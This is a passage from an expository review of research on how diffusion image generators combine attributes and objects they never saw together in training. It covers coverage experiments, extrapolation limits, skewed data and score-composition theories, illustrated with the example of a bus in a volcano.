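| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Colour and shape | Colour | 94.5% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
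| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Shape and count | Count | 69.6% | 83.7% | 46.4% |

At 75% coverage, most of the models recombined attributes almost perfectly. A small diffusion model can therefore draw a combination that was certainly absent from its training data, which no test of a commercial generator can establish.

The models probably scored low for position and shape at 25% coverage because they had learned defaults. There were 20 positions and four shapes, so a typical position appeared in training with only one or two shapes. A model could learn that a certain corner always contains a triangle, much as a web-trained model could learn that buses are always on roads. The models put the object in the right place 97.6% of the time but usually drew the wrong shape there.

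The pair of size and shape did worse than most pairs, but the errors were small. At 75% coverage, two thirds of the size errors were in triangles of one size, which were drawn about 8% too large when the rule allowed about 5%.

At every level of coverage, the models failed to combine shape and count. In 79% of the images at 75% coverage, neighbouring objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because models that combined colour and count usually succeeded at that coverage with objects spaced the same way, though they only had to draw circles. The shape and count grid also had only 12 combinations, with at most three held out at 75% coverage, so a few hard combinations could dominate the average. That may be why the count score fell as coverage rose.

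### Variety against quantity

Higher coverage normally also means more training images, so the table can't show which one helped. Sethi and colleagues separated the two effects by fixing the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and spreading them over 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 colour and shape combinations. Each combination had between 208 and 1,875 images. Models did better when trained on many combinations with few images of each than on few combinations with many images of each. Adding images without adding combinations brought no consistent gain.

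In a related experiment with about 15,000 images, the model got both attributes right in 38% of held-out images when it was trained on 8 combinations, 90% with 16 and 100% with 24. With 8 combinations and 8 colours, each colour appeared on just one shape in training.

The extra images may have helped little because they were so alike. Each showed one object in the centre, and images of the same combination differed only in background shade, slight shifts of colour and noise. Ten thousand photographs of buses on streets would vary far more. But in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) used images that also varied in ways such as position and orientation, and they also found that recognition models got better at recognising new combinations when trained on more combinations, but not when trained on more images of the same ones.

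Percentage coverage is also a poor guide to how much variety is enough. When Sethi and colleagues varied the number of shapes and colours, every model trained on an average of six or more colours per shape got all the held-out combinations right. With eight shapes and 16 colours, a single model did so at 25% coverage, or four colours per shape. With four shapes and 16 colours, the same coverage gave an average of 59%. They tested twelve grids, too few to tell whether the number of colours per shape matters more than the total number of combinations.

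If something similar holds for photographs, a model could put a bus in a volcano without training on pictures of buses in most settings. Pictures of buses on streets, on beaches, in snow, in garages, on ferries and in fields might be enough, and a million more of buses on streets would add little.

### New pairings against extrapolation

The same kind of model did much worse at extrapolating, getting only 51.5% of circle sizes outside the trained range right. The largest circles in training had a radius of 20 pixels, and the limit beyond that was fairly sharp, with every training run succeeding at 24 pixels but failing from 27 pixels on. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not help.

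The contrast is clearest in the models that combined position and size. At 75% coverage, they got the size right in 99.7% of new pairings, but in only 21.8% of images when the size was larger than any in training. Models that combined position and rotation got every out-of-range angle wrong and drew nearly every arrow at the closest angle they had trained on.

An out-of-range value for one attribute can also reduce accuracy on others that are within range. In a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour, asking for a position outside the trained area cut shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Out-of-range sizes did not have this effect on the other attributes.

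A bus inside a volcano is mainly a new pairing, because the training images include many buses and many volcanoes, so it is much closer to the task on which these models did well. But a prompt can introduce extrapolation without the tester noticing. If the image shows an entire crater a kilometre wide, the bus will be tiny, perhaps smaller than in any training photograph whose caption mentions a bus. Asking for a close-up of the bus avoids this.

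### Combining depends on every part

The order in which a model learns also matters. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, which makes eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on one combination and the three that differ from it in a single attribute. Three of the four held-out combinations were one attribute away from the nearest training combination, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, was two away.

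The model learned the trained combinations first, then those that differed from a trained one in a single attribute, and the small blue triangle last. Most of the training images showed red shapes, and the model learned to control colour later than shape or size. It could not draw the small blue triangle until it had learned to control colour, however well it handled shape and size.

Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden improvement by multiplication, since an image is right only if every attribute is right. These success rates are invented:

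| Shape | Size | Colour | Average of the three | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 67% | 16% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 93% |

Between the first row and the last, the average rises by about half, while the chance of a completely correct image rises almost sixfold. The model has only learned colour, but someone who looked only at finished images might conclude that it had suddenly learned to combine things.

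They also give a simple formula for this. If a model has a probability p of learning each skill at every step of training, the probability that it has learned all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, it takes 22 steps to reach a 90% probability of success for one skill, 32 for three skills and 44 for ten. Each additional skill adds a smaller delay than the one before.

The formula assumes that a model that has learned the parts can combine them without added difficulty. The experiment is only weak evidence for this assumption, because Okawa and colleagues calculated the score for a combination by multiplying the scores for its attributes, which makes a late jump in the combination's score likely. The formula is still a useful baseline, because only a score clearly below the product of the separate success rates would suggest that the pairing itself is a problem.

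In another experiment, one attribute value appeared in the training set only with triangles. When Okawa and colleagues asked for that value, the model drew triangles, even if they asked for circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this and sometimes erased what the model had learned before. A learned default may therefore be hard to remove, at least in a model this small.

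### When the missing combinations follow a pattern

Sethi and colleagues chose the training combinations largely at random, but the combinations missing from real photographs follow patterns. A volcano, for example, is nearly always behind other things and rarely surrounds them. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how such patterns affect a model.

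They trained diffusion models on pictures of two icons, one above the other, with captions stating which was on top. They described each training set with two measures besides coverage. Completeness is the share of icons that appear at least once in a given position. Balance measures how evenly an icon's appearances are divided between the positions. For an icon that is on top in a share q of its appearances, it is

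balance = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

An icon that is on top half the time has a balance of 1, one that is on top 90% of the time has 0.47, and one that is always on top has 0. A training set's score is the average balance of its icons, weighted by how often each appears.

With complete and balanced training sets, the models drew all the unseen pairs correctly, whether there were 30 icons or 90. When many icons had never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy never reached 100%, and with fewer icons it stayed below 50%. Coverage was a poor predictor of success. Some training sets covered far fewer combinations than others but did better because they were more complete and balanced. Skew in the captions, where a word appeared mostly as the subject or mostly as the object of the sentence, did less harm and mainly delayed learning.

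Chang and colleagues then repeated the test with photographs of two objects side by side, drawn from a set of 308 photographs of 15 objects. They kept coverage roughly constant. The table gives the measures as percentages.

| Completeness, two positions | Balance | Coverage | Unseen pairs drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 63 | 47 | 18.8% |
| 80 and 73 | 77 | 50 | 19.5% |
| 87 and 87 | 75 | 49 | 25.9% |
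| 100 and 100 | 73 | 44 | 10.2% |
| 100 and 100 | 88 | 49 | 28.5% |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 48 | 48.6% |

Training on the best set gave results almost five times as good as training on the worst, though the two sets had about the same coverage. The worst set was complete, so seeing every object in both positions was not enough when the split was uneven. Of the images that the researchers sorted by type of error, 42% had the right objects in the wrong order, which was the most common error, and only 14% were correct.

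This means that how well a model draws a bus in a volcano should depend partly on how many settings buses appear in across its training images. It should also depend on whether those images show other things inside craters, such as hikers or tents, and buses inside other things, such as tunnels. If they show volcanoes only as backdrops, the model might well draw the bus in front of the volcano.

### Scenes with several objects

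In May 2026, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, extended the method to rendered 3D scenes with up to ten objects. They used three grids of ten by ten values:

- the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube
- the colour of a group of spheres and the number of spheres
- the colour of a sphere and its direction from a brown sphere

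The researchers held out 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals from the ten-by-ten grid of combinations. Each diagonal contains one cell from every row and column, so removing it leaves each value with one fewer partner. With eight held out, 20 of the 100 combinations remained in training, and each value still had two partners. They trained models with about 90 million parameters on 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images and generated 50 images per combination. Separate classifiers, which were at least 99.9% accurate on real scenes, scored the images.

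Accuracy on the trained combinations stayed high for the two colours and for direction, but was lower and more variable for counting. Accuracy on held-out combinations fell in all three grids as the researchers removed more diagonals. The two colours were the easiest to recombine, colour and count were harder, and colour and direction were the hardest. With half the combinations held out, the models confused purple with red or blue and miscounted by one, but the wrong directions followed no clear pattern.

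More training images improved accuracy on held-out combinations here, unlike in the Visual Generative Lab. This may be because objects could appear anywhere in these scenes, so each extra image also showed a new layout. But even with more images, accuracy still fell as more combinations were held out of training.

Jeong and colleagues also made some values much more common than others, with 22,550 images of the most common and 3,000 of the rarest in a set of 100,000. This imbalance mattered less than how crowded the scenes were. The result doesn't contradict the finding about skewed positions, because here the researchers varied how often single values appeared, not which values appeared together.

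The counting results also showed why held-out combinations are needed. With 2,000 training images, the models counted almost perfectly, but only by reproducing those images. With 10,000 or 50,000, they had too many images to memorise, and accuracy dropped sharply. It recovered at 100,000, when the models had learned to count. A test using only values seen in training would have rated the models that copied above those trained on 10,000 or 50,000 images.

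The experiment whose images were most like unusual scenes paired recognisable objects, including a bicycle, a couch, a dog, a laptop and a horse, at varied camera distances and with objects partly hiding each other. Accuracy on unseen pairs again fell quickly as more diagonals were held out. The models often got the second object wrong or drew only one, just as Stable Diffusion drew Neuschwanstein Castle without the coaster.

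However, the first diagonal in this grid pairs each object with itself, such as two laptops. When only that diagonal was held out, every test image was supposed to show two of the same object, and drawing one laptop instead of two may be a counting error. The results with more diagonals held out are better evidence about new pairings.

### From coloured shapes to photographs

Okawa and colleagues warn that their observations should not be transferred directly to large generators. The conditions are very different.

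| | Experiments with shapes | Generators trained on web images |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | thousands to 100,000 | hundreds of millions or more |
| Parameters | 22 million to 350 million | 890 million in an early Stable Diffusion, billions in newer models |
| Request | labels or short, uniform sentences | free text |
| Attributes that vary | usually two to four | far too many to list |
| Background | plain or simple | cluttered, and often typical of the object |

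Some of these differences should make recombination easier for large models. Their training data shows most objects in many more than six settings, and Chang and colleagues found that models generalised better when they trained on more kinds of icon. But even a huge dataset covers only a small part of the grid. Uselis and colleagues checked adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M and found that most possible pairs, such as "melted apple", occurred rarely or never.

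Incomplete captions should make it harder for models to produce combinations held out of training. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on simple shapes and randomly left out each label 10% of the time. The models failed on several held-out combinations, even though the test requests were complete. Replacing exact values with coarse labels, such as "red" for a precise shade, also made recombination less reliable, and doing both was worst. Web captions are routinely both incomplete and coarse, so these results are consistent with the large improvement Degeorge and colleagues got from detailed captions on ImageNet.

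The type of generator also affects how well it combines features. Farid and colleagues trained two models on photographs of faces that included only some combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. A diffusion model could produce a blond man who wasn't smiling, a combination missing from its training data. MaskGIT, which builds an image by choosing pieces from a fixed list of codes, produced a badly distorted face. Other models that predicted continuous values without using diffusion also recombined features well, so the fixed list seems to be the main problem. Results for diffusion models may therefore not apply to every commercial generator.

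When Jeong and colleagues replaced labels with text passed through CLIP's encoder, accuracy on held-out pairings improved somewhat but still declined as they removed more from training. For exact quantities, using text greatly reduced accuracy. A model in the Visual Generative Lab got 96.8% of the unseen sizes within its training range right when it received the size as a number, but only 13.3% with CLIP's encoder. CLIP also seems to lose information about which object is where. Chang and colleagues could not reliably recover an object's role from CLIP's encoding of a new sentence, but they could from that of T5, another text encoder.

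The order of learning only partly carried over to photographs. When Okawa and colleagues repeated their experiment with faces, the model generally learned combinations one change away from the training combinations before the one two changes away. But it learned one of the new combinations before some of those it had trained on, probably because the photographs included more women than men.

For large generators, the evidence is indirect. Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion further on some combinations of colour and 3D shape, then used it to recognise objects rather than draw them. It identified 99.5% of single objects in held-out combinations. With two objects in the picture and three labels to choose from, it got 72.8% right, and it could not reliably tell left from right. The order of difficulty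 resembles that in the small models. But Stable Diffusion had already been trained on web images, which surely included red cubes, so the held-out combinations were missing only from the additional training.

Sethi and colleagues tested eight existing text-to-image models on single attributes. The best of them, FLUX.2 klein, put a red circle in the requested part of the image 89% of the time and drew the requested number of circles 58% of the time. None of the eight followed a requested size better than chance. These results confirm that large models also have trouble with exact quantities, but they don't test new pairings. The closest result on new pairings is still the average drop of 12 points when open models drew rare pairs of concepts instead of common ones. That drop is much smaller than the one in small models at low coverage, and it is consistent with large models having been trained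 on images of most objects in many settings.

Jeong and colleagues say that training large models from scratch is impractical for such experiments, but training a medium-sized one may be feasible. ImageNet has categories for both school buses and volcanoes, and generators trained on ImageNet alone can already draw many new combinations. A researcher could add a few hundred rendered pictures of buses in craters to one copy of the dataset and the same number of pictures of buses on roads to another, then train the same model on each. If both models drew a bus in a volcano equally well, the lack of that combination in the second dataset would not have hindered the model.

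## Theories of how a generator draws a combination it never saw

Small diffusion models can draw combinations that researchers held out of training. This is odd because a model that met its training objective perfectly would only return images from its training set. A model must fall short of that objective to produce new images, and several theories try to explain why it falls short in ways that make those images useful.

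### Why a perfect fit would return only training images

Most of these theories are about the score. If p(x) is the probability of an image x, the score is the direction in which to change the pixels so that the probability rises fastest:

score(x) = ∇ log p(x)

During denoising, p(x) is the probability of a noisy image, and the generator follows the score from pure noise towards a clean picture. Learning to remove noise amounts to learning the score, because of an old statistical result that Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, use:

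score(x) = (average clean image given x − x) / σ²

Here σ² is the noise variance. The average covers every clean image that could have produced the noisy image x, weighted by how probable each is.

With a finite training set, the only clean images that could have produced x are the training images. Suppose there are two, each a single pixel, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy pixel has the value 0.6. If σ is 1, the probability that the pixel was originally white is 52%, so the average is a middling grey. If σ is 0.2, the probability is 92%, and if σ is 0.1, it is 99.995%. As the noise falls, a perfect model moves the pixel towards white, which makes white more probable still, so the pixel never ends up grey. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback. With millions of photographs, the same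 process ends at one of them, so a perfect model can draw a bus in a volcano only if the training set has a picture of one.

### Different training faces, same generated face

Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed how far real models depart from this. They trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of celebrity portraits and gave both the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 training images each, the networks reproduced their own training images. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any training image.

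The networks had 7.6 million parameters, and the portraits were 80 by 80 pixels. A thousand portraits contain 6.4 million pixels, roughly one per parameter, while 100,000 contain 640 million. The larger set was far too big for the networks to store, so they had to learn something about faces in general.

The networks learned the same thing, which suggests that their design favours certain solutions. According to Kadkhodaie and colleagues, the networks remove noise by breaking an image into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its smooth areas, then shrinking the weak patterns. This method suits photographs, but the networks did much worse when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, even though the scrambled pictures contained the same information.

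This is strong evidence that diffusion models can generalise, but only to new faces of the usual kind. Both training sets came from the same collection, so they shared the same patterns. Two models trained on separate halves of the web would presumably also both draw buses on roads.

### New images from small patches

Kamb and Ganguli's theory goes further and predicts individual images. It applies to convolutional networks, which calculate each output pixel from a neighbourhood of input pixels and repeat the same calculation across the whole image. The network's score for a pixel therefore can't depend on anything outside that neighbourhood. Shifting the input also only shifts the output, so the network has no information about where in the image a pixel is.

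Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible score estimate under each restriction. With small neighbourhoods, the formula is almost the same as for the perfect model, except that each pixel has its own set of probabilities, based only on the patch around it. The bus's wheel can then move towards one training image while the rock beside it moves towards another.

| Restriction | What the best possible model produces |
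|---|---|
| None | training images |
| Same calculation everywhere | training images, possibly shifted |
| Small neighbourhoods | mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | mosaics of training patches in any position |

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels. The perfect model can produce only those two images, while the local model can produce any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. The local model can therefore produce an image that is half black and half white, but not a single white dot on black, because eight of the nine pixels in the neighbourhood centred on the dot are black. The number of images the local model can produce grows exponentially with image size.

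To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the resulting images. The formula used only one thing from the trained networks, the neighbourhood size at each stage of denoising. They measured the match with r², which is 1 if the prediction accounts for all the variation in pixel values. For networks without attention, the median was about 0.9 or higher on four collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces). On faces, the predictions for one type of network were more accurate when patches could be used only in their original positions. That network's neighbourhoods could cover the whole image, including the edges, so it could locate each pixel.

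The theory also explains the familiar fault of garments with the wrong number of legs. Neighbourhoods start large and shrink to less than about five pixels late in denoising. Distant parts of a garment then develop separately, and nothing constrains the total number of legs. Both the formula and the networks produced trousers with three legs.

In the bus example, a generator could therefore take tyres from street photographs and rock from crater photographs without having stored a picture containing both. Somepalli and colleagues would count a copied bus as memorisation, but patches a few pixels wide are far smaller than a bus. But the neighbourhoods are larger early on, and the theory doesn't rule out larger copied pieces.

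The theory also doesn't explain why the patches should form a whole bus. Many generators use attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a network that had attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 that a model that only returned training images would have scored. In many cases the network seemed to turn the formula's rough mosaic into a recognisable object, and the theory doesn't explain how.

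Researchers also disagree about where the locality comes from. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, found a similar local tendency across various network designs. The cause may therefore lie partly in the images themselves, where nearby pixels are usually the most informative.

### When two conditions add up

None of this involves a prompt. A theory of how a model could combine "bus" with "volcano" has to relate the score for both words together to the scores for each word alone.

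Call the two conditions a and b, and suppose they are independent given the image. This means that for someone who can already see the image, learning that a applies gives no further information about whether b does. Then

p(x|a, b) = p(x) · p(a|x) · p(b|x) / p(a, b)

Bayes' rule gives p(a|x) = p(x|a) · p(a) / p(x), and the same for b. Substituting both leaves

p(x|a, b) = constant × p(x|a) · p(x|b) / p(x)

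Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the constant disappears because it doesn't depend on the image:

score(x|a, b) = score(x|a) + score(x|b) − score(x)

The last term prevents double counting, since the other two each include whatever makes an image probable in general. If the formula held, a model could compute the score for a bus in a volcano from its separate scores for buses and volcanoes.

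Take an image with only two values, the brightness of the object and the brightness of the background. Without a prompt, each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. "Bus" moves the object's mean to 3, and "volcano" moves the background's mean to 5. The score of a normal distribution with variance 1 is its mean minus the current value, so:

| | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| score(x\|bus) | 3 − x₁ | 0 − x₂ |
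| score(x\|volcano) | 0 − x₁ | 5 − x₂ |
| minus score(x) | + x₁ | + x₂ |
| Sum | 3 − x₁ | 5 − x₂ |

The sum is zero at (3, 5), so the most probable image has a normal bus and a bright volcano, even if no training image had both.

Now suppose the glow of the lava should make the bus brighter by 2. The correct answer is then (5, 5), but the sum is still (3, 5), because neither word alone carries information about lava shining on a bus. The generator would draw the bus and the volcano but get the lighting wrong. The independence assumption fails here because an object brightness of 5 is evidence of a bus and a volcano together, beyond what it indicates about each separately.

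#### What goes wrong during denoising

The formula has a further problem, because a generator applies it to noisy images. A clean picture shows whether there is a bus and a volcano. A very noisy one shows neither, and then the word "bus" does make "volcano" less likely, because the two seldom appear together. *CFGComposer* (2026), a paper on generating movement from sound and text, points out that independence given the clean image doesn't guarantee independence given the noisy one. The exact formula needs an extra term:

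∇ log [ p(a, b|x) / ( p(a|x) · p(b|x) ) ]

The fraction has the same form as the one in PMI, but it applies to a particular noisy image. A pure-noise image gives no information, so the fraction is the same for every x and the extra term is zero, however rare the pair is. The extra term is also zero for clean images if the conditions are independent given the image. The errors occur at noise levels between these two. In the lava example, the extra term is (2, 0), which equals the missing light.

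Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, show that noise alone can cause large errors. One of their examples gives half weight each to a very narrow and a very wide normal distribution. If the variances are 0.01 and 100, the correct combination has a variance of about 0.02, but adding the scores during denoising produces a variance of 1, 50 times too large. The brightness example avoids this problem only because all its variances are equal.

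Soiffer and colleagues consider a different error more serious. The formula requires accurate scores for each condition, but a network learns accurate scores only where it has plenty of training images. In the brightness example, only about one bus image in 3.5 million would have a background as bright as 5, so the network would have to estimate the score for "bus" with hardly any examples from that region. They found that this error often outweighed the one caused by noise, and that a method designed to correct the noise error could make this one worse. They conjecture that in some such cases no efficient change to the sampling procedure can fix the problem for an ordinary diffusion model.

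#### Combinations with no overlap

The formula fails if the combined scene is impossible under either condition alone. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, give the example of a model trained on images with exactly one object. Under the condition "an object in the lower left", an image with two objects has probability zero, so the product is also zero. When they combined such conditions anyway, the model often drew no objects at all.

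Replacing the general score with the score for an empty background worked much better:

score = score + Σ [ score(object i) − score ]

Each bracketed term then changes only the pixels around one object, as if the model were pasting objects onto an empty scene. This worked for several objects but got worse as more were added, because objects overlap and cast shadows on one another.

Bradley and colleagues also tried adding scores from SDXL. "Photo of a dog" plus "photo, with red hat" gave a dog in a red hat. "Photo of a dog" plus "photo of a horse" gave a strange result, since both prompts determine the main subject. They suggest that a horse and a field of yellow flowers combine well because horses are usually in the foreground and fields in the background. A bus and a distant volcano should combine well for the same reason. Putting the bus inside the crater is harder, because the volcano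 then has to surround it.

#### Adding scores against asking for both at once

A commercial generator normally receives the whole prompt at once and doesn't add separate scores. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, using pictures of two handwritten digits side by side, with some pairs held out of training. They generated 300 images for each of eight held-out pairs. Their diffusion model made 323 errors when given both digits together and 171 when the researchers added the scores for the left and right digits. For flow matching, a related method that learns the direction of travel from noise to image, the errors fell from 158 to 99.

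The diffusion model got most of the benefit early in denoising. Using the sum for only the first 15% of the process raised accuracy from 87.2% to 92.5%, which fits Huberman and colleagues' finding that early steps settle an image's layout. The network had evidently learned the separate digits better than it could combine them in one request. But digits in separate halves of an image hardly affect each other, so the test suits the formula unusually well.

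*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to parts without names. The method starts from one example of an unseen combination, finds typical images that the model associates with it, and multiplies their probabilities. It did better than simpler methods on coloured digits and faces. Because it needs an example picture of the new combination, it shows that the model contains useful parts but doesn't show that a prompt can combine them.

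### Which pixels should depend on which words

Bradley then studied a single network that receives all the conditions at once. In the theory's ideal case, each condition controls its own region of the image, and the regions are independent of one another. Bradley proves that an image distribution has this structure exactly when the score at each pixel depends only on the pixels in the same region and on the condition that controls that region.

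If the regions are independent, the probability of the image is a product with one factor per region, and its logarithm is a sum. Changing a pixel affects only one term of the sum, so the score at that pixel depends only on the region containing it. Conversely, if changing one region never affects the score in another, the logarithm must split into separate terms, one per region. Adding noise to each pixel independently preserves this structure, so the problem described by Soiffer and colleagues doesn't arise.

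The brightness example without lava light has this structure. The object's score, 3 − x₁, depends only on the object and the word "bus". With lava light, the score becomes 5 − x₁, and the 5 depends on both words. A model would get the lighting wrong if it kept the two words completely separate, and it might fail to combine them at all if it mixed them freely.

#### Drawing more objects than in training

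Bradley tested the theory on rendered scenes of simple 3D objects. The models trained on images with one to three objects and then had to draw more, at locations given in the request. This tests extrapolation in the number of objects rather than a new pairing of object and setting. But if a model has the right structure, the task in each region is still familiar, because the model only has to draw one object there or none.

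One network received the locations as a grid that marked every object, another as a grid that marked only one object chosen at random, and a third as a list of all the coordinates. For the last two, Bradley also built versions that denoised the image in overlapping patches, using only the locations within each patch. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw.

| Location information in training | Ordinary network | Network with local patches |
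|---|---|---|
| Grid, all objects marked | 7 | not tested |
| Grid, one object marked | 2 | 9 |
| List of all objects | 3 | 9 |

To measure locality, Bradley removed one location from the request and checked where the score changed. Early in denoising, the change was concentrated around that location in the network that reached seven objects, but not in the two ordinary networks that failed. Across several models and stages of training, networks with more local responses generally drew more objects.

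The patch experiment is the strongest evidence, because it changed the model's structure while keeping the training images the same. When Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole image, the grid model failed again. A patch model trained only on single objects could draw five objects, although some merged. However, the standard for success was generous. A model passed if at least half its images had the right number of objects and at least 90% had no more than two missing. The patch model with the list also often put objects in the wrong place.

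#### From locations to words

Most words don't control a fixed region of the image. "Watercolour" affects every pixel, and "volcano" may affect the light on everything in the scene. Bradley responds that the separation may exist in a different description of the image, where some numbers represent style and others content. The proof also holds for such descriptions, but the network would have to learn the right description and how to convert it back into pixels, with a different version for each noise level. Bradley says it is unclear how feasible that is.

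The evidence from SDXL is mixed. Bradley took a prompt that asked for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right, removed one word at a time, and measured the effect on the score. Each word had almost the same influence at different places in the image, so "dog" did not act mainly on the left. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the requested positions.

The separation was somewhat clearer inside the network. Bradley compared the network's activity on 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories. Similarity averaged 0.41 to 0.47 between prompts from the same category and 0.27 to 0.33 between prompts from different categories. This agrees with the observation that a dog combines more easily with a hat than with a horse. But complete separation would require a similarity of zero, and the ratio of same-category to different-category similarity, 1.4 to 1.6, was hardly higher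 than the 1.42 Bradley measured in the pixels.

Bradley also tested a model trained on 50 million Flickr images, whose captions are searchable. A cat eating sushi, the earlier example of a probably unseen scene, was in the training set, in a caption about a mural. The search found no cow jumping over a candlestick, yet the model drew some plausible ones. Bradley calls that combination "definitely absent", but a keyword search can't establish this, since captions leave out much of what images show.

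### What the theories predict for unusual scenes

The clearest prediction is that generators should include both parts of an unusual scene more reliably than they get the interaction between them right. A bus and a volcano may both be recognisable, but the bus may lack an orange glow, cast its shadow the wrong way or have no lava reflected in its windows. Scoring content and lighting separately would test this, with a bus on a street at sunset as the ordinary comparison. If the lighting score falls much more than the content score, the generator is behaving like the sum. If neither score falls much, the generator has probably learned how lava lights nearby things from pictures of rocks or hikers and applied that to the bus. The formula can't do this from "bus" and "volcano" alone, but a network that receives the whole prompt might.

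The theories also suggest that some pairings should be harder to draw than others that are equally rare. Objects that occupy separate parts of the picture should combine more easily than objects that overlap or change each other's appearance. A van on the Moon, with the ground below it and a black sky behind it, should be easier than a van half sunk in lava. No large test of image generators has compared such scenes while holding their PMI constant.

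None of these theories can predict how often a current generator will succeed. Kamb and Ganguli's predictions are for small images generated without text prompts, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used convolutional networks. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further support for the wave-like patterns in convolutional networks, but transformers, the attention-based networks behind many newer generators, did not appear to produce them. Some of the mathematics applies more widely. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2026) uses the same independence assumption for generators that build images from a fixed set of codes. However, Bradley considers it an open question whether local mechanisms explain what large text-to-image models do.

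A language model that rewrites the prompt can supply an interaction that the image generator would have missed. Suppose it adds "orange light from the lava falls on the bus". In the brightness example, this is a third condition, which raises the object's mean by 2. Adding its score, and subtracting the general score once more, moves the result from (3, 5) to (5, 5). The lighting would then be right, even though the image generator would still be adding separate parts.
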